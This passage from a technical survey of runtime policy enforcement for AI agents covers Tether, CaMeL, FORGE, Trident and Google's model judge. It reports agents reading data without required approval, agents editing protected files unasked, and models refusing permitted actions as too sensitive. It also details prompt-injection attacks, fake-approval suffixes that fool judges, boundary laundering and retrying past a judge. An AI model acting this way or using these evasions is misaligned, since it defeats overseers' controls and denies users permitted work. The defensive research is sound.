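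Most spending limits work with much simpler rules. Ray also proves that a program can always answer the question if counters only go up, each rule compares one counter with a fixed number, and the counters for different recipients don't interact. This covers a cap per recipient, a login requirement before access, and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes permission. Dogwood's sliding windows don't meet these conditions directly, because the total can fall as old orders drop out. Ray uses fixed periods instead, such as calendar days that a trusted clock supplies.

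### When the facts are uncertain

The enforcement theorem assumes that the facts are correct. An amount or an order number can meet that standard, but "this email contains personal data" usually comes from a classifier that makes mistakes. Ray proves that, without further information, no rule built on a classifier can improve on the classifier's own best trade-off between missed violations and wrongly blocked actions. The proof assumes that blocking one action doesn't affect what the agent proposes next.

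That assumption often fails because an agent may try another route after a refusal. Ray describes two systems that have the same classifier and behave the same way when no action is blocked. After a block, one stops, while the other may attempt another violation. No test on recorded runs can distinguish them, so a company has to test its check with the agent running and reacting to refusals.

Ray also describes a limited guarantee. The company can keep the risk of any violation in a run of H steps below δ by setting the classifier to miss at most δ/H of the violations at each step. For a 5% risk over 20 steps, that means missing at most one violation in 400. The guarantee requires that the harmful examples used for calibration resemble the violations the agent will attempt. An attacker can break that condition by rewording the text that the classifier reads. If this raises the miss rate by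 one percentage point at each step, the guaranteed limit rises from 5% to 25%. In Ray's experiments, a short suffix claiming an administrator's approval raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges.

Small risks, like small purchases, can also add up over a history. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that wants to send material based on two messages to an outside service. A classifier estimates a 45% chance that the first message contains a company's secrets and a 25% chance that the second does. With a threshold of 50% for each message, both pass. But the chance that at least one contains secrets could be as high as 70%, depending on how the two are related. Their method would block the call because it calculates an upper limit on the combined risk without assuming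 that the classifier's errors are independent. It assumes, however, that attackers can't influence how often the classifier fails.

### Typed tools and the shell

Dogwood's share-sale rule is precise because the sale tool is typed, with separate fields that each have a fixed meaning. The "shares" field always contains the number of shares. A shell tool usually has one field for a command, and the same command can have different effects depending on the state of the computer.

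*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent may upload a status report to GitHub but must not send out the company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, then copies the inventory into the report file and runs the same upload command again. This second upload would leak the inventory. A rule that looks for the inventory's file name in upload commands would miss it. A rule against all uploads after the agent has opened the inventory would stop the leak, but it would also block every harmless upload for the rest of the session.

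Tether is a monitor that checks what a command does instead of how it is written. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the real file system and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy while it records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. Tether translates these calls into eleven kinds of action, such as "copy" and "upload", and compares them with the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards both. It also attaches a sensitivity label to each file and passes the label on with every copy, a simple form of tracking where data came from. The report file becomes sensitive after the copy, so Tether blocks the second upload.

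System calls don't show whether a script that reads one file and then writes another has copied anything from the first into the second. Tether assumes it has, which avoids missed leaks but causes false alarms. For example, a search through the whole disk opens every file, including secret ones, so Tether treats the agent as having read the secrets and blocks later actions. Of 74 harmless runs that Tether wrongly stopped in tests, 17 had this kind of cause. In another 50, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, for example while installing a package, though Sistla and colleagues consider those refusals justified.

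The tests used recorded runs from two benchmarks of software and system administration tasks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. With its default rules, the model judge in Claude Code caught 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. The comparison includes only runs in which Tether can trace and interpret every action, which makes its perfect score less impressive. It excludes runs with programs that continue in the background or changes inside databases, which Tether can block but not follow in detail. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy on runs from the benchmarks, so it may perform worse on new tasks.

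Tether's guarantee depends on the translation from system calls to actions. In the team's tests, an attacking agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against early versions, partly because Tether didn't follow hard links, which give one file several names. The rate fell to zero after repairs over three versions. The team could trace each failure to a definite bug and fix it, which is rarely possible with a model judge. But no repair will let Tether detect harmful code changes in a file the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make.

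They also argue that logs like Dogwood's are poorly suited to tracking data through a shell. Dogwood stores events but doesn't label files, so a rule has to list each step between the secret and the upload. An agent can get around the rule by making one more temporary copy than it covers, and AgentCore allows only three history operators per rule. Tether doesn't yet support counts or spending limits, so the two tools solve different problems.

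The other approach is to give the agent less than a full shell. AWS has released Strands Box, a sandbox that applies Dogwood rules to an agent's commands, but Sistla and colleagues couldn't include it in their tests because its built-in shell doesn't run arbitrary Linux programs. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a system whose scripts can reach the computer only through named operations, each of which a Cedar rule must authorise. Such systems can make rules about commands almost as precise as rules about share sales, but they block programs that a developer might need.

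## Deciding by where the data came from: CaMeL and its successors

In the kettle refund, the right and wrong account numbers look alike, but one comes from the shop's record of the order and the other from a customer's email. Tether already uses a file's origin when it marks a copy of the inventory as sensitive. A check can go further and attach a record of its origin, called provenance, to every value an agent handles.

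CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in the 2025 Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, decides whether an action runs by where its data came from. It keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions, rather than trying to make a model resist prompt injection.

### A program written before anyone reads the email

CaMeL builds on a pattern that uses two language models. Willison, who invented the pattern, describes it again in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A privileged model that sees only the user's request plans the work, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text.

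Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the supplier contract, and adds that Bob's address is in the latest email about it. The privileged model turns this request into a short program in a restricted version of Python, roughly like this:

```
email    = latest_email(about="supplier contract")
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", email, EmailAddress)
contract = get_file("supplier contract")
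send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the privileged model. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an answer, which the interpreter accepts only if it has the form of an email address. The interpreter also tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value computed from another inherits its sources.

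Now suppose the latest email comes from an attacker. It states that Bob has a new address, and it instructs the assistant to send the payroll file there as well. The payroll instruction fails because the program has no line that fetches the payroll file, and the quarantined model can't add one. The false address is more dangerous because it has the right form. In Willison's original pattern, the assistant would send the contract to the attacker, a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out. CaMeL's interpreter, however, has the following tags when it reaches the last line:

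| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The email | An outside sender, so untrusted | The user |
| The address | The email, so also untrusted | The user |
| The contract | The company's drive | The user and Bob, at his usual address |

Suppose the policy allows a file to be sent only to someone who may already read it. The attacker's address is not on the contract's list of permitted readers, so the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user to approve it. If the email had been genuine and contained Bob's usual address, the call would have passed, even though the address came from an untrusted source.

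The kettle refund would fail in a similar way if a policy refused any account number that came from an email.

### What holds however badly the model is fooled

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between protecting an agent's control flow and protecting its data flow. Control flow is which tool calls the agent can make, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is the movement of values into those calls. CaMeL protects control flow because the privileged model finishes writing the program before any untrusted data arrives, so even a persuasive email can't add a step.

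CaMeL's argument doesn't require any model to recognise an attack. OpenAI's reviewer, which has to recognise attacks, caught 99.3% of prompt injections in one test. Willison considers 99% a failing grade in security, because attackers will search for the remaining 1%.

The security of the data flow depends on how good the policies are. Untrusted text can also influence which branch of a program runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They adapted CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer through screenshots, where a plan might include the step "if there is a cookie notice, close it". An attacker can make an advertisement look like a cookie notice, so that the agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's website. The click follows the plan, so the control flow is intact. A policy about data is hard to apply here, because the coordinates of a click don't show what it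 will do.

Plans for such agents are also much longer, averaging about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches for an agent with ordinary tools. The adapted system kept at most 57% of the performance of the strongest models.

The guarantee also assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency, but CaMeL's does not. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies two gaps, one of which involves branches that don't run. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a deadline. When the email mentions none, the interpreter skips the change, and "no" can keep its trusted tag even though the email determined the result.

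The other gap is CaMeL's retry loop. If a program fails, the privileged model receives an error message and writes a new program, so the message can carry information from untrusted data into the new plan. CaMeL censors these messages, but without a formal guarantee that nothing gets through. Garby, Gordon and Sands put the whole loop inside a language whose interpreter they proved correct. These gaps are faults in CaMeL's implementation that other developers can repair, whereas branch steering is possible whenever data can influence a plan.

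### The AgentDojo results and what later tests found

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging. In the attacked runs, a tool returns text containing a planted instruction, such as one to leak the user's emails.

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks. The figure varies greatly with the underlying model. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares CaMeL's published result for GPT-4o with its own measurement of an undefended agent. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but without attacks it solved 53.6% of the tasks, 29 points fewer than the undefended agent. It also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

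These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models have changed and other teams have repeated the test. *Trident* (2026), which presents a newer system, includes reruns with two later models:

| Model | Tasks solved, undefended | Tasks solved, CaMeL | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (published CaMeL result) | 83.0% | 53.6% | 57.7% | 0% |
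| GPT-4.1 (rerun) | 82.5% | 42.3% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (rerun) | 86.6% | 46.4% | 0% | 0% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports another rerun with the same pattern. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. The team had to adapt CaMeL's code to its test setup, which may have lowered the score.

*ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's extra cost to writing the program, interpreting it, retrying after errors, and making additional calls to the quarantined model. With GPT-4.1, the reruns cost 3.4 cents per task with CaMeL and 1.2 cents without it.

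In the last row of the table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so AgentDojo's standard attacks can no longer show what CaMeL adds. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had a second language model remove suspicious text from tool results before the agent read them. With GPT-4o, this filter also stopped every attack and the agent still solved 74.1% of the tasks, so they concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak.

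CaMeL compares poorly with the alternatives on AgentDojo alone, because a filter or a newer model gives the same protection and lets the agent complete far more work. The case for CaMeL rests on attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. A filter may miss a cleverly worded malicious instruction, but CaMeL's control flow doesn't depend on that instruction's wording.

### When one agent writes another's instructions

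Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL for a single agent, but many companies now have one agent hand parts of a task to others. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues warn in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that this can happen with CaMeL agents.

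They built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. A coordinator was asked to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. It could call a database agent and a notification agent, which could send Slack messages and emails. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

The database agent returned the records, and the coordinator's quarantined model summarised them. No privileged model had yet read the planted text. The coordinator then put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the message as a request from its user and showed it to its own privileged model. That model added a line to its program that emailed the data to the attacker.

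Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. They also prove that if agents can pass what they read into one another's instructions, and at least one tool returns untrusted data, some request will let that data change another agent's plan.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and data. The instruction goes to the receiving agent's privileged model, and the interpreter rejects it if it depends on a tool's output. The data travels separately as named variables with their tags attached. The coordinator would therefore write "send the summary to the recipient" and pass the summary as a variable that the notification agent's privileged model can't read.

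The team tested this on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the tools, using five models and 949 attacks on each. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded on average. Separate CaMeL protection for each agent reduced this to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL reduced it to zero. Every attack that got past the separate protections used boundary laundering. An attacker who knew about this weakness could presumably exploit it more often than the benchmark's standard attacks did.

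On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, separate CaMeL protection lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, separate protection lowered it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85. Better models seem to write programs that anticipate more of what can happen.

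Most of the remaining failures occurred, as with single agents, because the program couldn't respond to something that emerged only while it was running. In some runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one. The program that had requested the data continued without detecting the substitution. The team ran all these tests without data-flow policies, so the results concern control flow only.

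### Rules over a graph of events

CaMeL requires developers to replace the ordinary agent loop with a program and an interpreter. FORGE, described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), keeps the loop. The agent can read anything its tools return, and FORGE checks each action against a graph of what came before it.

The graph records messages, tool calls and results as events. An arrow from one event to another means that the first may have influenced the second. The rules are in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from known ones. One policy, in words, is:

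tainted(e) if e is untrusted input, or e depends on a tainted event

secret(e) if e is sensitive input, or e depends on a secret event

deny(a) if a sends data outside, and tainted(a), and secret(a)

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a document from a vendor, and the document contains an instruction to send internal data to an outside address. If the agent obeys, FORGE derives the following facts:

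| Event | Tainted | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary | No | No |
| The agent receives the vendor's document | Yes | No |
| The agent receives an internal file | Yes | Yes |
| The agent tries to email an outsider | Yes | Yes |

FORGE blocks the email. If the agent had not opened any sensitive file, it could have sent an outsider a summary of the vendor's document, because FORGE forbids only the combination.

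The first two rules refer to themselves, so they follow a chain of any length. If the agent copied the secret through twenty intermediate steps, the email would still count as secret, whereas extra copies can defeat a Dogwood rule.

A language model can use anything in its conversation, so FORGE assumes that each new message depends on everything the model has read so far. This assumption is safe, but it means that one untrusted document taints all later actions in that conversation, and a strict policy will then block most useful work.

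Palumbo and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They compared two policies, both enforced through FORGE. One came from FIDES, an earlier system by Costa and colleagues, and forbids any consequential action once the conversation contains untrusted text. The other looks at each action's arguments and checks whether the user asked for the effect and whether the destination has an acceptable origin. In all three conditions, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after every batch of tool results:

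| Condition | Tasks solved without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| FIDES policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Policy on individual arguments | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The policy on arguments let the agent solve nearly twice as many tasks as the FIDES policy, with almost the same security. The benchmark counted some attacks as successful even though FORGE had blocked them. Without these, the attack success rates are 0.3% for the FIDES policy and 0.2% for the policy on arguments. The remaining attacks affected only the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check in this test.

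FORGE can also enforce approvals that involve several agents. In a system that looks for side effects of medicines, agents needed a supervisor's approval before reading drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. They read labels without approval 40 times in 15 trials when they had only their ordinary instructions, but never with FORGE, and they still reached the correct answer in all 15 trials. The average trial took 67 seconds with FORGE instead of 59, partly because an agent that was refused had to ask for approval and try again.

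FORGE guarantees that no action the policy forbids will run, as long as every relevant action passes through the monitor and the graph contains the right facts. It can miss an action if the agent's code opens a network connection through a library that FORGE doesn't monitor. Its guarantee is also narrower than CaMeL's in one respect, because the model that chooses the actions has read the attacker's text, so the attacker can steer it towards any action the policy permits.

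### An invoice that decides what the agent does

CaMeL writes the program before reading any data, which suits requests that name every step. But much office work can't be fully planned in advance. The kettle shop's support agent can't know whether to refund, replace or apologise until it has read the complaint. *Trident* reports that only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks have a plan that depends on what the agent reads, so the benchmark leaves out much of this problem.

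The Trident paper introduces ReplanInject, a benchmark in which 43 of 45 tasks leave part of the plan to untrusted content. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, its policy blocked a call unrelated to any attack because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed.

Trident divides the work among three models. A planner chooses the actions, a data model reads untrusted text, and a policy model writes the rules for the task. The policy model receives only trusted material, such as the user's request and the administrator's rules, and it finishes its initial rules before the data model opens any email. A reference monitor, which is ordinary software, checks every output of all three models.

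In the designers' example, a manager named Jane has forwarded a caterer's email about a staff event. The user asks the agent to do what the email requests, pay the invoice and tell Jane. An attacker has added a line stating that the caterer's bank details have changed. The payment then proceeds in four steps:

1. The policy model selects a template that the administrator wrote earlier. It permits one payment of at most $5,000 to an account that comes from a vendor record on file. The template leaves the account blank.
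2. The planner sends the data model a form about the email. The form asks whether there is an invoice, which of the three vendors on file sent it, and what the amount is. The planner sees the first two answers. The amount stays sealed, which means that the planner can pass it to a tool but can't read it.
3. The agent looks up the caterer in the vendor records, and the monitor copies the account from that record into the template.
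4. The planner proposes the payment. If it uses the account from the record, the monitor allows it. If it uses the account from the email, the monitor refuses, because that value has the wrong origin.

The email can therefore influence which vendor gets paid, but it can't introduce a new account. It can also influence how much is paid, because no trusted record contains the amount. A false invoice for $4,900 in the caterer's name would pass, and the caterer would be paid. The user can reduce this risk by stating a lower limit in the request.

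Trident also measures how much the planner learns from untrusted text. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice among three vendors carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Together they have six possible combinations, so through these answers an attacker can only pick one of six. The administrator sets a budget β for such answers and a budget σ for feedback, such as whether a call succeeded. Trident's designers proved the following limit and checked the proof in Lean:

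number of different courses of action an attacker can choose from ≤ 2^(β + σ)

The limit assumes that the models' random choices and the user's decisions stay fixed. If both budgets are zero, the attacker can't change the agent's course at all.

With realistic budgets, the limit is too high to give much protection. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for feedback, depending on the model. Budgets of that size allow between about 17 million and 69 billion courses of action, and a single bit is enough to do harm if the policy permits a harmful choice. In the main tests, the designers set the budgets so high that they never took effect, and they attribute the good results to the sealed values, the policies and the user's approvals.

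Those approvals matter for the comparison with other systems. When a proposed call satisfies the administrator's rules but goes beyond the rules for the task, Trident asks the user. The following results are for GPT-4.1 on attacked runs, and assume a user who approves every request:

| System | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0% |
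| FIDES | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% |

CaMeL can in principle ask the user about a doubtful call, but in this test a refused call ended the run. FIDES completed about seven times as many tasks once users could approve its blocked calls, so approvals may also explain much of Trident's lead over CaMeL. Trident still did better than FIDES with approvals, and it asked users less often. But with Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% of tasks and Trident 64.4%.

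No ReplanInject attack succeeded against Trident if the user rejected every approval request that displayed the attacker's call. The team assumed users would do this and didn't test real people. Trident made about one request per attacked run, and only 6% to 9% involved the attacker's call, so someone who answers these requests all day will find nearly all of them harmless. Debenedetti and colleagues had already warned that users who face constant prompts may start to approve everything, and that somebody has to write and maintain the policies.

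The monitor gives little help when the user asks the agent to follow instructions in something it reads, as in "do what this email says", because the attacker's instruction looks just like the ones the user wanted the agent to follow. For such tasks, between 14% and 28% of attacks succeeded if the user approved everything.

### A clean origin and a wrong value

Trident accepts the caterer's account because it comes from the vendor records. If a fraudster had phoned the accounts department a month earlier and persuaded an employee to change the record, the payment would still pass every check. Trident assumes that administrators will trust only sources that no attacker can alter. A typing error in a trusted record causes the same problem, because the wrong data still comes from a trusted source.

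*ConfGuard* addresses this problem in factories, where agents read sensor data and order maintenance. Arunkumar and colleagues give the example of a tool call containing a false prediction that a healthy machine will fail after three more operating cycles. The prediction comes from the proper sensors and software, so a provenance rule accepts it. But an attacker may have altered the sensor readings, and even a slight alteration can greatly change the predicted life.

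ConfGuard checks whether the prediction is physically possible. A machine's remaining life doesn't rise without a repair, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. If ConfGuard has accepted a prediction of 80 cycles, the prediction ten cycles later should be about 70. Both 110, which could hide an approaching failure, and three, which could trigger a needless replacement, would be implausible. Predictions are never exact, so ConfGuard allows a margin set from the records of undisturbed machines. It passes implausible cases to a person.

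A second check applies a fixed rule to the same prediction and compares the result with the agent's decision about urgency. This catches an agent that has good data but follows an instruction planted in a repair manual.

Arunkumar and colleagues tested the plausibility check on 10,196 stretches of engine data, against an attacker who knew how it worked. With the check in place, the attacker could distort decisions about healthy engines undetected in 4.6% of cases, down from 52.9%, and could hide the problem in failing engines in none, down from 15.1%. The check sent 2.7% of undisturbed cases to a person, below the target of 5%. But ConfGuard doesn't protect the rest of the work order, so neither check will detect a planted instruction that alters another field and leaves the urgency unchanged.

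The method works because engines wear out in a predictable direction. Few business records change so predictably, and a bank account number has no plausible range to check against. The kettle shop could compare a refund with the price of the order, but if a vendor's account changed, it would have to call the vendor on a number it already had and treat the new record as untrusted until the vendor confirmed it.

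## A second model that reads the company's rules: Google's semantic governance policies

Many company rules depend on what a text means. A finance department may forbid staff to share unreleased results, but an email tool has no field that records whether a message contains them. A person or a language model could usually tell by reading the message.

With Google's semantic governance policies, a company writes its rules in ordinary English, and a model judge compares each proposed tool call with those rules and with the user's request. Google released the feature in preview on 20 November 2026, according to *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action* (Faisal, 2026).

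### Between the model and the agent

Amazon's AgentCore Gateway sits between an agent and its tools, while Google's judge acts one step earlier. According to Google Cloud, after the agent sends the conversation to its model, a server called Agent Gateway intercepts the model's response and passes any proposed tool call to a policy engine, along with the company's rules and the chat history. The judge can therefore review even a call to a tool on the agent's own machine, which would never pass through a gateway to outside services.

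The engine makes two checks:

- The call must match what the user asked for. If the user wants a summary of a calendar and the model proposes sending an email, the engine denies the call.
- The call must comply with the company's rules. If a rule forbids automated refunds above $75, the engine should deny a refund of $89.

If the call passes both checks, the response reaches the agent unchanged. If it fails either one, the engine replaces the response with a denial message, so the agent has no call to run. The message normally includes the judge's reason, which the agent can pass on to the user.

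AgentCore also lets an administrator describe a rule in English, but a model translates the rule into Cedar once, and a solver can analyse the result. Google's judge instead interprets the English rule at every call, which makes rules easy to write and change but leaves no formula for a solver to analyse.

The intent check protects users from other people's instructions, but it doesn't protect the company from its users. If the kettle customer asks the support agent directly for a $450 refund to a new account, the refund matches the user's intent, so only a company rule can stop it. A vague request also gives the check little to compare an action against. In one of Google's examples, Jordan tells an agent to read new emails each morning and "process what you can". An email then instructs assistants to forward all incoming mail to a stranger. Jordan clearly didn't mean that, but a planted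 request to confirm a meeting or pay a small invoice might pass as processing.

### Three calls by a finance agent

Google illustrates the system with a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, describes its single rule. Until the earnings release, unreleased quarterly results may go only to addresses at example.com, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". The model proposes three calls:

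| Proposed call | Did the user ask for it? | Does it comply with the rule? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the results to the company's controller | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Email the results to an outside investor and a personal Gmail address | Yes | No | Deny |
| Delete the drafts in the Forecasts folder | No, hidden text in a document ordered it | The rule doesn't mention deletions | Deny |

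The controller runs the company's accounting and needs the figures. A list of permissions can include sending email, but that permission covers both the message to the controller and the one to the investor, so the company can't use it to allow only one of them.

The message to the investor shows why the company's rule has to override the request. The employee asked for this email, so it passes the intent check, but the rule forbids it. Faisal notes that the judge denies the whole call, not just the copy to the Gmail address. A Cedar rule, unlike a list of permissions, could block every outside address. But it would also block a message to the same investor about a meeting time, because no field distinguishes that message from one containing the results.

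In the third case, the agent has permission to delete drafts and deleting them breaks no rule, but nobody on the finance team asked for it. The same call would have been right if the employee had typed a request to clear out the Forecasts folder. A list of permissions doesn't include who asked for an action, so it would allow both deletions. CaMeL would also stop the planted deletion, because its program would contain no line that deletes drafts.

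### Verdicts that can change

Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer whom Pogorelec quotes, warns that verdicts may vary because a language model produces them. The judge may refuse a call on Monday and allow the same call on Tuesday. Such variation helps anyone who can try repeatedly. Suppose the judge wrongly allows a certain forbidden email 2% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

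1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is about 33% for 20 attempts. A limit on repeated refusals, like the one in Codex, would reduce this risk.

Sehrawat recommends trying rules in dry-run mode before enforcing them. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* explains that in this mode the engine evaluates every call and logs its verdicts and reasons, but blocks nothing. An administrator can check the log for legitimate calls that the judge would have refused, then reword the rule.

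Dry runs expose false positives much better than false negatives, because each needless refusal appears in the log with a reason, while a wrong approval looks the same as a correct one. The team therefore has to add its own dangerous calls, as OpenAI did to test its reviewer. A dry run also never blocks the agent, so the log can't show what the agent would try after a refusal. Ray raised the same objection to tests on recorded runs.

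In Google's published sample log entry, the judge used 1,859 tokens to approve one refund. The recorded reason was that the refund matched the user's request and complied with a rule about the length of the order ID. One line of ordinary code could check that length without error and with almost no computation.

The judge decides only from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the company's rules, so Sehrawat advises companies to put facts such as the earnings date in the instructions. If the company postpones its release by a week and nobody updates the date, the judge may allow emails up to a week too early. To enforce the rule "refund only to the card that paid", a kettle shop would need the agent to look up the order first, so that the card appears in the conversation. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, by contrast, can look up missing facts itself.

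The engine gives no verdict on streamed responses, which many applications receive piece by piece as the model writes them, so Google Cloud tells customers to turn streaming off. The engine also gives no verdict if the agent reaches its model through a type of address that the company forgot to include when it connected the gateway. Meeting Anderson's requirement that a check must always be invoked therefore depends on correct configuration. If the engine breaks down, Google's sample settings block the affected requests.

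Google plans to test the feature on AgentDojo, according to Faisal, but a good score against that benchmark's standard attacks would now show little.

### The same action with two histories

The planted deletion and the requested one differ only in what led to them. *Same Action, Different Justification*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, presents a benchmark built from pairs like this. Each pair contains two histories that end in the same irreversible action, with the same tool, target and parameters. In only one of them does an authorised path lead from a user's instruction to the action. A defence succeeds on a pair if it allows the action in that history and refuses it in the other.

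Filters that search the action for suspicious keywords separated none of the pairs, since the two actions are identical. Model judges did better when the difference showed in the user's request. But they saw no record of the steps between the request and the action, and three commercial models failed in much the same places:

| What distinguishes the two histories | Judges without path evidence | With path evidence |
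|---|---|---|
| What the user visibly asked for (two types of pair) | Separated | Separated |
| An ambiguous request | Varied by model | Separated |
| How much authority someone delegated to the agent | Near zero | Separated |
| Whether a verifiable chain leads back to the user | Near zero | Separated |

The kettle shop illustrates the last two rows. Suppose a coordinating agent hands a complaint to a refund agent. In one history it passes on authority to issue refunds, and in the other only authority to look up orders, but the refund call looks the same in both. Or suppose a trusted log records every step from a manager's instruction to the refund in one history, but has a gap in the other. When the judges got broken chains wrong, they usually allowed the action, which is the dangerous kind of error.

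A stronger model would not fix this, because a judge can only guess between two histories that look the same to it. The paper's system, Causal-Chain Authorization, receives trusted records of where the instruction came from, what authority was delegated and which steps the log covers. It also checks that the action fits the user's intent. With these records it separated all five types of pair, and its check took a median of 0.1 milliseconds.

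The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the system received trustworthy information about exactly the things that differed. The experiment is good evidence that a check needs such records, but not that a company can easily produce them. The paper also reports that information can follow a valid path and still be false, a limit the system shares with Trident. The system also can't weigh conditional evidence, such as a manager's approval of a refund only if the photograph shows a crack.

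Google's judge has more information than the judges in this experiment because it reads the chat history. But that history can contain false claims. If another agent writes that the finance director has approved an email to an investor, the judge can't verify the approval.

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models trusted context of this kind and tested whether the acting model itself made the right decision, without a separate judge. In one of its 135 pairs, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to a colleague. A header from the harness identifies the memo's author either as a verified colleague, in which case the agent should comply, or as an unverified outsider, in which case it should refuse. The models got both halves right in 5.8% of pairs without such context, and in 49% with labels on the sources and a list of what the user may do.

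The team then calculated that a perfect check, one that blocked every unauthorised call, would raise the score only to 63%, because in the other 37% of pairs the models failed to carry out an allowed action. When they gave a reason, it was most often that the material was sensitive. A judge based on a similar model might be just as cautious and deny many actions needlessly. On pairs that depended on the author, six of the ten models did worse with both kinds of context than with the source labels alone, by up to 15.6 points.

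*ToolFence* shows one way to give a judge better evidence about a single call. Its controller, a program outside the model, can label each argument as coming from the user, a named tool or the model itself. The judge is instructed to accept a value from a tool only if the user explicitly asked the agent to get it there. In the kettle refund, the account number would be labeled as coming from the email, so the judge could reject the number even if the email's story were convincing.

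### Beyond Zero and reasoning behind every access

Google's security teams want to put similar reasoning behind every access decision, for employees as well as agents. In 2014 the company described BeyondCorp, which checks the user and the device before granting access to an application, wherever the request comes from. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) proposes deciding separately on each action and each piece of data. Fixed rules set a minimum level of protection. Above that minimum, a reasoning engine allows the action, denies it or issues a challenge, based on who is asking, what they are working on and how sensitive the data is.

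The system does much of its analysis in advance because there is too little time for lengthy reasoning while a request waits. AI models process staff records, project assignments and documents to produce labels, such as which customers an employee serves or how confidential a file is. Quick rules compare these labels at the moment of access. Slower analysis detects patterns across many actions, such as a person opening far more files than colleagues in the same role.

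This changes where mistakes occur. Google's semantic governance judge might misread one email and get the next one right. If a Beyond Zero model labels a secret strategy document as routine, a quick rule will let the wrong people open it every time until someone corrects the label. But people can inspect and correct a stored label before it does harm.

Valente and Zalewski give the example of SalesGenie, an agent that is allowed to read sales reports but tries to open a strategic planning document. BeyondCorp would allow this, because the agent and its user both have valid identities and devices. Under Beyond Zero, the document is labeled "Highly Confidential", and a rule requires a matching work assignment. The user handles financial services accounts in the Northeast and has recently tried to open other unrelated material. The system therefore issues two challenges. The user must confirm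 that they intended the agent to open the document, and the team that owns it must approve. If the user fails these challenges and the slower analysis finds signs of data theft, the system restricts the user's access, usually without human review.

A challenge is a sensible response to an uncertain judgement because an innocent user loses some time but can still finish the task. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) reports that early deployments inside Google have improved detection of access abuse, but it gives no figures.

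### When a judge is worth its mistakes

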